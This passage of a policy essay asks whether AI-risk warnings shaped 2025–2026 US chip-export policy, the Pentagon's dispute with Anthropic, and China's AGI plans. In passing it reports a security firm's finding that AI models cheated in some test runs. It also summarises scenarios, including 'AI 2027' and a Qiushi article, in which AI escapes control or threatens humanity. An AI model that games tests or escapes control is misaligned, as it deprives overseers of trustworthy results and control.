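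Sacks had described the AI industry of 2025 fairly accurately, but his evidence could not settle the question. In an intelligence explosion, leads stay small until AI takes over most of the research, so both theories predict close competition before then. Sacks allowed for this better than Krishnan did, noting in the same post, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also covers, that the race was "highly dynamic" and could change. Since then, AI has taken on more of the work of AI research, which makes Krishnan's remark look premature.

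Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on the idea that officials who doubt the decisive advantage should feel less need to race. But Sacks and Krishnan also doubted the danger, and a government that sees little risk in racing can want to race even for an ordinary prize. In the worked example, a state facing the modest prize needed only 25 per cent confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back. With both dangers set to 0, the condition becomes 2p > 4(1 − p), and the state needs to be more than 67 per cent confident. A government can reach this position without Bostrom's argument, and one that had heard the warnings and dismissed them would behave much like one that had never heard them.

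### Selling chips to China

In May 2025 Sacks posted that the AI diffusion rule, Biden's system for controlling chip sales worldwide, "must go" if America was to win the AI race. Five days later the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. The decision followed directly from the idea that winning the race means winning market share, because the rule limited how many chips friendly countries could buy.

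Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's 2023 limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, but reversed the decision that summer and then agreed that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. But Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that America had given China a way around its biggest constraint.

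Sacks's argument holds only if Huawei would otherwise take Nvidia's place. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told lawmakers in June that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. If Lutnick was right, Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia for some time, and the sales mainly gave Chinese developers computing power they would otherwise have lacked.

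It is also doubtful that the theory caused the reversal. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, describes a White House that had come to use export controls as a bargaining tool. In May 2025 Washington restricted chip-design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, and lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. The administration had closed the National Security Council's technology directorate, which had helped to design Biden's controls, and the Commerce Department's export control office had lost at least 30 per cent of its policy and licensing staff. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dealt directly with Trump, who called the H20 "obsolete" in language that two analysts recognised from Nvidia's private talking points. The trade negotiation and Huang's persistent lobbying might have been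 enough to produce the decision, and the idea of winning through exports gave officials a respectable way to justify it.

An unnamed official defended the deal by pointing out that the H20 now needed a licence, which it had not needed under Biden. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in July that the most advanced chips should stay out of China, and the Action Plan called for new controls on parts of chip-making machines. But Trump was already considering a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip, the B300. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that even at half its normal performance, it would outperform the H100, which Biden had banned. Saif Khan, who helped to design Biden's controls, said that unlimited sales of such a chip would in effect cancel those controls, because a Chinese company could buy more chips to make up for the weaker performance. In December 2025 Trump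 announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an improved H100, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so these companies now need a licence to rent large numbers of them. According to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the consultancy's findings, providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. The consultancy found that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China despite the controls, and that the rule had already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business.

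Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licences for AI chip exports to five more countries. But it exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule, which had remained on the books for 18 months after its planned repeal was announced. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, sees the exemption as a gift to the large American cloud companies. The exemption fits Sacks's idea of winning, since those companies can keep building abroad with American chips. The limit on renting does not fit it, because a Chinese company that rents Nvidia's chips is using and paying for the American stack. By then Sacks was no longer AI czar. Huang had resigned from Nvidia days before the department announced the rule, though he soon returned,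 but officials would have needed much longer than that to write it.

No single theory of the race easily explains these decisions. The administration would not have allowed sales of the H200 if it expected a decisive advantage, and it would have let Chinese companies rent chips if it cared only about market share.

### What Vance took from "AI 2027"

The best evidence that the risk thinkers reached the top of the administration is Vice President JD Vance's May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Vance mentioned that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". The previous guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*), so the paper was almost certainly "AI 2027".

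Kokotajlo and his co-authors had published "AI 2027" that April. It is a detailed fictional forecast in which an American company automates its AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. In one ending, the American government is too afraid of losing to slow down, and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and brings its AI under control.

In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat 2025), Douthat asked Vance whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know. He said China might not pause, and Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He did not dismiss the danger or rule out a pause. But although he had read a story in which the race itself destroys everyone, his first concern was still what China would do. He was in the same position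 as the state in the worked example that sees both a large prize and a great danger.

Vance's answer was one remark in a long interview rather than a policy, and other parts of the conversation suggest that he did not expect AGI soon. He compared AI's effect on jobs to that of cash machines, which changed what bank tellers did without eliminating their jobs. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots. He had already set out his opposition to strict regulation at a summit in Paris in February, two months before "AI 2027" came out, so "AI 2027" can't explain that position.

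Vance came closer to the idea of a lasting lead when he talked to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. He put America's lead over China at 12 months to two years and warned that if the Chinese caught up, "we may never, ever have an edge" over them in AI again, according to The Blaze. The Action Plan makes no such claim about permanence. But Vance was describing a permanent loss of America's advantage, which could leave the two countries level. The remedies he mentioned were training more scientists and cutting regulation of energy projects.

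People who advise the armed forces may have been more likely to believe in a decisive advantage. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the security scholar Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2027 at roughly zero, but he reports that the fears in "AI 2027" are widely shared among defence intellectuals. These include the fear that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless, and the fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. This is one well-placed observer's impression, as he cites no survey or official document.

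### A Manhattan Project without AGI

Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. It told the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that grew out of that project, to connect its supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models that would speed up work on problems such as nuclear fusion, new materials and chips. The Action Plan had already called for automated laboratories and better scientific data.

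The order describes a race for technological dominance, but it contains no claim that the first country to finish will keep its lead and no goal of building AGI. A government that wanted to win through the feedback loop Bostrom described would have concentrated on automating AI research, and most of the order is about other sciences. Faster research on chips may still help start that loop.

### Who made the policy

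Investors and former technology executives held most of the important AI jobs. Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal and had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. Vance had worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his Senate campaign. Transformer also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted the event at which the administration launched the Action Plan, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*.

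People with these backgrounds could easily believe that selling American technology would make America safer, and some of them stood to gain if it sold well. We can't tell from their careers which motive was stronger, but their careers do show that access, which was strong evidence of the risk thinkers' influence in 2022, is mostly evidence of the companies' influence in 2025.

The risk thinkers had some access too. Vance had read Kokotajlo. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who had asked for an AGI programme, became an under secretary of state. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Action Plan, knew the debate about AI risk well and had opposed SB 1047. Sacks also knew the arguments but regarded the people who made them as adversaries. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by billionaires in the effective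 altruism movement. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he warned that such pessimism could make America lose the race.

The policy's timing and wording are both evidence against the warnings having influenced it. Trump's party had promised the repeal before R1 and "AI 2027" came out. Trump had also signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI in February 2019, when hardly anyone in Washington took AGI seriously, and Kratsios was already working on technology policy in the White House. The Action Plan's language about standards, exports and jobs could apply to almost any important industry. The motives officials have stated are similarly ordinary. Ball told The Wire China after leaving the government that it was "a nice lie" that export controls were meant to keep advanced AI from China's army, and that their real purpose was economic competition. Vance's remarks are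 the main exception.

The older rivalry with China, the companies' interests and the shock of DeepSeek's R1 would probably have been enough to produce this policy even if nobody had written about catastrophic AI risk. Trump would still have wanted America to win, and his advisers would still have wanted fewer rules and more exports. But the Action Plan might well have lacked its research on AI control and some of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The administration would also have had less to repeal, because people worried about catastrophic risk helped shape Biden's rules on safety testing and chips. Their clearest influence on the race in 2025 was through those rules, which Trump's officials made a point of abolishing.

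## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

The Trump administration wanted American AI to dominate the world, but in February 2026 it ordered every federal agency to stop using one of the best American models, after its maker, Anthropic, refused to let the armed forces use it for every lawful purpose. Within days, two critics, Casey Mock and Gary Marcus, blamed people who warn about AI's risks, arguing that their years of talk about its enormous power had made officials want to control it.

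### From the contract to the ultimatum

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Amodei had argued since 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority over China and other adversaries, and American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, the company's model, that year. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of it undisputed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and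 could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

That autumn the Defense Department, which the administration had renamed the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on a new platform called GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand beyond Anthropic, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

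Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the department was refusing to rule out by contract things it said it did not want to do, and the dispute was mostly about who should decide how Claude could be used.

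Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

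Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

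### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the department has installed it. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, though she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

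The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, which deals with security in government purchasing, and in April declined to suspend the designation. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for regarding Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court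 probably would.

As of December 2026, Anthropic has won against the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The department has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other officials kept working with the company. In April, White House officials discussed its new model, Mythos, with Amodei. News reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it.

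### Mock's and Marcus's argument

Mock published his essay on 2 March, and New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reproduces much of it. He compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched McDonald's advertisements all day and then passes a McDonald's in his parents' car. The advertisements stand for the risk thinkers' warnings. For years, Mock writes, these thinkers insisted that AI was the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. Policymakers and journalists largely accepted this, and so gave up the argument for governing AI like any other technology. Then people with little patience for legal limits took power in Washington. Mock thinks the risk thinkers failed to plan for impulsive politicians because they had spent so long imagining disobedient machines.

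Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, endorses this in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He adds that the warnings were free publicity for AI companies, which became rich and powerful on the promise of AGI, and that they helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He attributes Hegseth's aggression to hype only "perhaps in part", but goes on to say that governments have taken the technology by force.

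Landau-Taylor had predicted a year earlier that a government convinced of AI's importance would use it for military purposes. In Mock's version, the struggle is between a government and a company in its own country, so the argument doesn't require a foreign rival. It doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage either, because officials would want control of any technology they thought important enough. The argument could therefore be right even if nobody in the Pentagon had heard of an intelligence explosion. That also makes it harder to test, since many people besides the risk thinkers were telling the Pentagon that AI was important.

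### What Hegseth said he wanted

Trump's post of 27 February and Hegseth's are both about authority over the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Trump wrote that the decision about how to fight wars belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appointed. Neither post mentions China, AGI, superintelligence or a lead of any kind.

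Hegseth's January strategy memo, headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026), gives the critics more evidence. Hegseth predicted that AI would redefine warfare over the next decade, and he called this transformation a race. But he planned to compete using existing AI. In a passage quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, he asked the armed forces to redesign their work as it would have looked "if current AI technology existed when they were created". According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Michael complained that the department had used too little AI. Like Alexandr Wang's 2023 argument to Congress about fast adoption, this reasoning doesn't depend on the winner staying ahead permanently.

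Hegseth's actions also fit badly with a belief in decisive advantage. A defence secretary who thought the best AI would soon decide who ruled the world would hardly throw out one of the best models. Hegseth also told Amodei that he had many other vendors. He could have tried to keep Claude through the Defense Production Act, but he instead acted on the threat that drove it out. Marcus is therefore wrong that the government took Claude by force, although it did threaten to.

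Officials wanted Claude badly enough to make the threat, and the government was discussing Mythos with Anthropic weeks later. Both facts show how much they valued the technology, and a defender of Mock could cite them. But Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, a use that government agencies could test for themselves.

There is unusually good evidence of how the department received one of the risk thinkers' warnings. In his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to stop democracies from using it to create a new kind of totalitarianism. The government included the essay in the official record of its decision. If such warnings made officials want AI's power, this one might have done so, but they treated Anthropic's public statements as a sign of hostility. Michael listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons it had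 become a risk, and Hegseth derided "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Hegseth could still have borrowed ideas from people he despised, but nothing in the record suggests that he did.

### How far ordinary causes go

Any defence ministry would dislike a supplier that might refuse a request during a war. Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Thayer (2026), who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, defends the designation on these grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A general could make the same complaint about a satellite company that reserved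 the right to choose which battles its images could be used for.

Claude was also hard to replace. Scott Alexander, who sided with Anthropic, had heard that the only other model properly connected to the Pentagon's classified systems was Grok, which was less capable. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, he suggests that Hegseth faced the tedious job of connecting a competitor's model, felt slighted by the refusal, and turned the dispute into a personality clash. This is guesswork about Hegseth's mood, but it would explain why the department did not quietly buy from another company at the start.

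Politics explains the severity of the punishment better than either cause does. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the negotiations had become public. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. On either account, the government acted out of anger at a supplier or distrust of it, which a supplier of a quite different technology could also have provoked.

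The warnings therefore explain the Pentagon's actions poorly on most of the five tests. Officials had encountered the risk thinkers' ideas, but their wording and stated motives were about command, and the ordinary causes would probably have been enough to make them act as they did. The warnings explain Anthropic's actions much better. Amodei's reasons for the two bans concerned current models and law, but the company also said that giving up the bans "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its founders had left OpenAI because they worried about AI. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other vendors had never raised such concerns. Mock is right that the movement behind Anthropic helped cause the dispute, but it did so mainly by producing a company that would refuse to give up the bans.

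Some people who wanted America to lead in AI still sided with Anthropic against Hegseth. Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's chip controls, and Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's Action Plan, signed the same brief supporting the company.

### What security leaders told OpenAI

Mock's claim that policymakers had largely accepted the risk thinkers' premise can be checked against what some of them said. On 6 February, three weeks before Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI published *AI and International Security*, a paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) thank 18 people for speaking to them. Most were former officials, including several from the Biden administration, or leaders of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. They included Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, and OpenAI's own chief economist. None held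 a post in Hegseth's department, so the paper is evidence more about the people who advise and staff governments than about those who made this decision.

Uncertainty was the main theme of the interviews. No interviewee expressed confidence that they could predict the future of AI or knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's joint AI centre, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it. These accounts suggest that the government had not already accepted that AI would be decisive.

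Many of the interviewees thought the deciding factor would be how well armed forces absorbed the technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that couldn't absorb it to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The remark closest to Bostrom's view came from Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, who said the most important thing was to "get there first". But the advantage Fitch imagined was economic. A country would quietly use AI to develop fusion power or a $500 electric car and so come to "own the economy of the world".

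Decisive advantage appears mostly in the authors' own analysis. They cite *Situational Awareness* and "AI 2027" for the idea that a small lead could be enough, but leave the question open. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a country that is behind might attack the leader if AI improved abruptly, but they see little reason for it to do so if AI improved gradually.

They also explain how a modest lead could have an abrupt effect in war planning. Suppose a manoeuvre looks attractive but turns out to be a trap nine decisions later. A side whose AI can plan reliably only eight decisions ahead will not see the trap, while an opponent whose AI can plan ten ahead can set it deliberately. (The numbers are only illustrative.) The opponent would then have options that the first side could neither use nor detect, although its AI was only slightly better. This would be a military advantage, but it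 would last only until the first side's AI could plan two decisions further ahead.

OpenAI sells to the Pentagon, so it had an interest in the paper's conclusion that governments need more information from AI laboratories and closer work with them. The paper also presents only a selection of remarks. But OpenAI would gain more by showing officials convinced of AI's importance than by showing them confused, so the paper's evidence of confusion is fairly credible. The paper shows that by early 2026 the risk thinkers' essays had become part of the discussion about AI and national security but had not settled it.

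### Were the forecasts hype?

Mock and Marcus also say that the risk thinkers were wrong about AI. Mock wrote that their forecasts had failed "nearly without exception". Marcus reprinted a list of language models' weaknesses from an essay he had drafted in the summer of 2025. He wrote that the models broke the rules of chess and miscounted letters, and that he struggled to find any field in which they truly acted without human help. He saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists except in menial work such as autocomplete for programmers. He thought it laughable to expect all of these problems to be solved within three years.

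Much of that list was out of date by late 2026. The Quantum Insider reported in November that a start-up's research system, running an Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. That same month, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, which is an early form of the feedback loop that the risk thinkers had predicted.

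The risk thinkers' forecast of lasting dominance has much less support. Several American companies have models of similar ability, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. Nobody has yet gained the kind of lead that Bostrom described. Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by about 2027, which is still a year away. So the risk thinkers predicted AI's abilities much more accurately than Mock and Marcus did, but their claim that the first country to build such AI would gain lasting dominance remains untested.

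Marcus's claim that the technology was too unreliable for war was better supported. Amodei gave the same reason for refusing to allow autonomous weapons. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported that Anthropic's latest generally available model, Claude Fable 5.2, had cheated in 4.1 per cent of its test runs, and that the rates for other companies' models ranged from under 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

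The government cited this unreliability against Anthropic. Michael warned of a "black box" with hidden biases, and at the appeal hearing in May Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Risk thinkers have long warned that nobody fully understands what happens inside these systems. Officials used a similar argument to exclude Anthropic while buying equally opaque models from its competitors. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was inherently no riskier than other models of its kind.

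A false forecast can still persuade a government, so the quality of the forecasts doesn't show whether they influenced the Pentagon. But the two parts of Mock's and Marcus's case weaken each other. If AI had been mostly hype, officials' eagerness for it would have been puzzling, and the warnings would have been a good explanation. Because the technology worked, their eagerness needs less explanation. Hegseth's department had been using Claude for well over a year when he praised its capabilities, so it could judge them without relying on forecasts.

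## How China responded

Triolo's self-fulfilling prophecy comes true only if China starts racing to AGI because of what Americans did or said. Since 2022 China has spent heavily on making its own chips and cut off minerals that American factories need, and its leading AI companies now talk openly about AGI. These developments have several causes, and most of them have little to do with AGI, though a hawk could call all of them racing.

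### China's aims before the controls

In July 2017 China's State Council said it wanted the country to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Obsolete describes the plan's other targets as fairly ordinary industrial ones. The AI industry was to be worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Obsolete converts to about $190 billion. A 2024 forecast put the US market at $224 billion by the same year. A government that expected machines to take over most intellectual work would surely have set a higher target.

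China planned to compete in AI five years before the American controls, but its plan gives no sign that it was racing to AGI. Until October 2022 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing could have gathered them into a single state project but did not. Transformer found no concerted move to centralise computing power after that date either.

The physicist Steve Hsu talked to scientists and investors in China in 2024 and described the conversations on his podcast. He later said that the Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, including AGI and superintelligence, although top officials were less easily impressed by visionaries than Americans were. He had met "quiet confidence" in China that American restrictions would not stop it. Hsu was correcting a summary by Gwern, who took him to mean that China would let the Americans spend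 the money, then copy whatever worked and sell it more cheaply. People often cite Hsu as a witness that China wasn't interested in a race, but the version of his account that circulated was Gwern's summary.

That is evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, but not evidence that China was indifferent. Hsu visited two years into the chip controls, so if they had provoked a crash programme, someone with his contacts might have heard about it.

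### AGI in the plans of 2025 and 2026

China's most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Officials wanted to spread AI through the economy, partly to raise growth and partly to cope with an ageing population.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, mentions AGI. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to encourage work on agents, robots and other kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The change came after the American measures.

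The five-year plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online post that quotes the Chinese wording. The post suggests that the drafters may not have understood what AGI would mean. Luong's explanation, that the Chinese term means AI with broad uses, seems more likely. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan points out that the government's annual work report does not mention AGI. She infers that Beijing sees it as a research goal some years away.

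Two other passages could support a more worried reading. The government plans to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", and a list of brain-research projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". But the government was still only planning to study the clusters fourteen months after OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, which is slow for a country entering a race.

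Experts disagree about how urgent the plan is. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in the DigiChina collection, counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and notices military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions". He thinks the plan has a lot in common with Trump's Action Plan. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models. Both descriptions are fair, because the drafters were ambitious about putting AI into factories, clinics and ministries but cautious about building AGI.

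China used its most urgent language about its supply chains rather than AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China promised "extraordinary measures" to help it lead in AI and other technologies. In Euclera's translation, the phrase is "unconventional measures", and it applies to chips, machine tools, basic software and other weak links in China's supply chains. The next passage, on frontier research, covers AI but does not use the phrase.

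Chinese leaders have mostly talked about AI in the same way. *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official version of Xi's July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, introduces AI as the successor to steam power, electricity and the internet. But Xi also asked "How to get along with thinking machines?", which suggests that he sees AI as different from those earlier technologies. In September, before Trump and Xi met, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described officials who cared most about widespread use of AI that they could monitor and steer.

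Then, in November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned, much as Bostrom had, that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But the article was about losing control of AI, the part of the risk thinkers' warning that American officials, according to the critics, ignored.

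### Companies that do want AGI

In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent nearly four hours telling investors that AGI was his company's only real aim. A transcript leaked in July, and *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that one of the investing institutions confirmed it was genuine. Liang called products for consumers and businesses by-products, and he refused to work on video generation because he thought it had little to do with intelligence. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) describes him as pursuing an ultimate goal rather than short-term gains.

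He also expects AI to improve itself. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a collection of extracts, lists the stages he expects: step-by-step reasoning, then agents, then systems that keep learning, then a "singularity", and finally robots. Once a system can keep learning, he said, it can develop its own next version. This is the feedback loop in Bostrom's argument, but Liang draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He said that history would abandon anyone who tried to keep AI's benefits for themselves, and he intends to publish even his strongest model, which someone seeking a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to do.

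Other Chinese companies have similar ambitions. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese firms now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

A Chinese state fund owns part of DeepSeek, a company whose declared purpose is AGI. 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, reports that DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June, raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. The national AI industry fund invested alongside Tencent, the retailer JD.com and others. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, more than any other investor. The state fund's investment is the best public evidence for a state drive towards AGI, but a government that takes a small stake beside a retailer is backing a promising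 company rather than running a state programme like the Manhattan Project.

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed the industry what a language model could do. OpenAI's example explains what he is trying to build much better than an American official's speech does, so his ambition does not seem to come from Washington either.

### Whether China could be hiding a programme

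In 2024, Michael Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that Chinese progress could surprise them. But a hidden programme would need chips, and outsiders can estimate roughly how many China has.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Their organisation, Epoch AI, studies trends in AI. They identified the cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out that the buildings probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, together equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as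 much computing capacity.

Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s for Horinger, the top of which is about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. They found two other Chinese sites that might match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

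The same figures allow a rough test of Kuiken's worry. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and each does about 0.76 times the work of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 per cent of Colossus 2, so a secret project on the American scale would have been short of chips even if it had taken all of them. The main gap in this argument is smuggled Nvidia chips, which SemiAnalysis estimates draw about nine times as much power as Horinger's computers. To use them secretly, Beijing would have had to take them from the companies that bought them and install them out of sight of satellites or across many small sites.

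China's behaviour during a chip shortage doesn't show what it would do with enough chips. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, the export controls may have given China a reason to race while depriving it of the chips it would need. But Beijing did not start an AGI programme when it could still buy those chips, so the shortage can't fully explain its restraint.

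### Making chips at home

China wanted its own chip industry long before Biden's controls. The state's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan when it opened in 2014 and about 204 billion in a second round in 2019, an increase of about half. The third round came after the controls, in May 2024, and was worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than two-thirds larger than the second.

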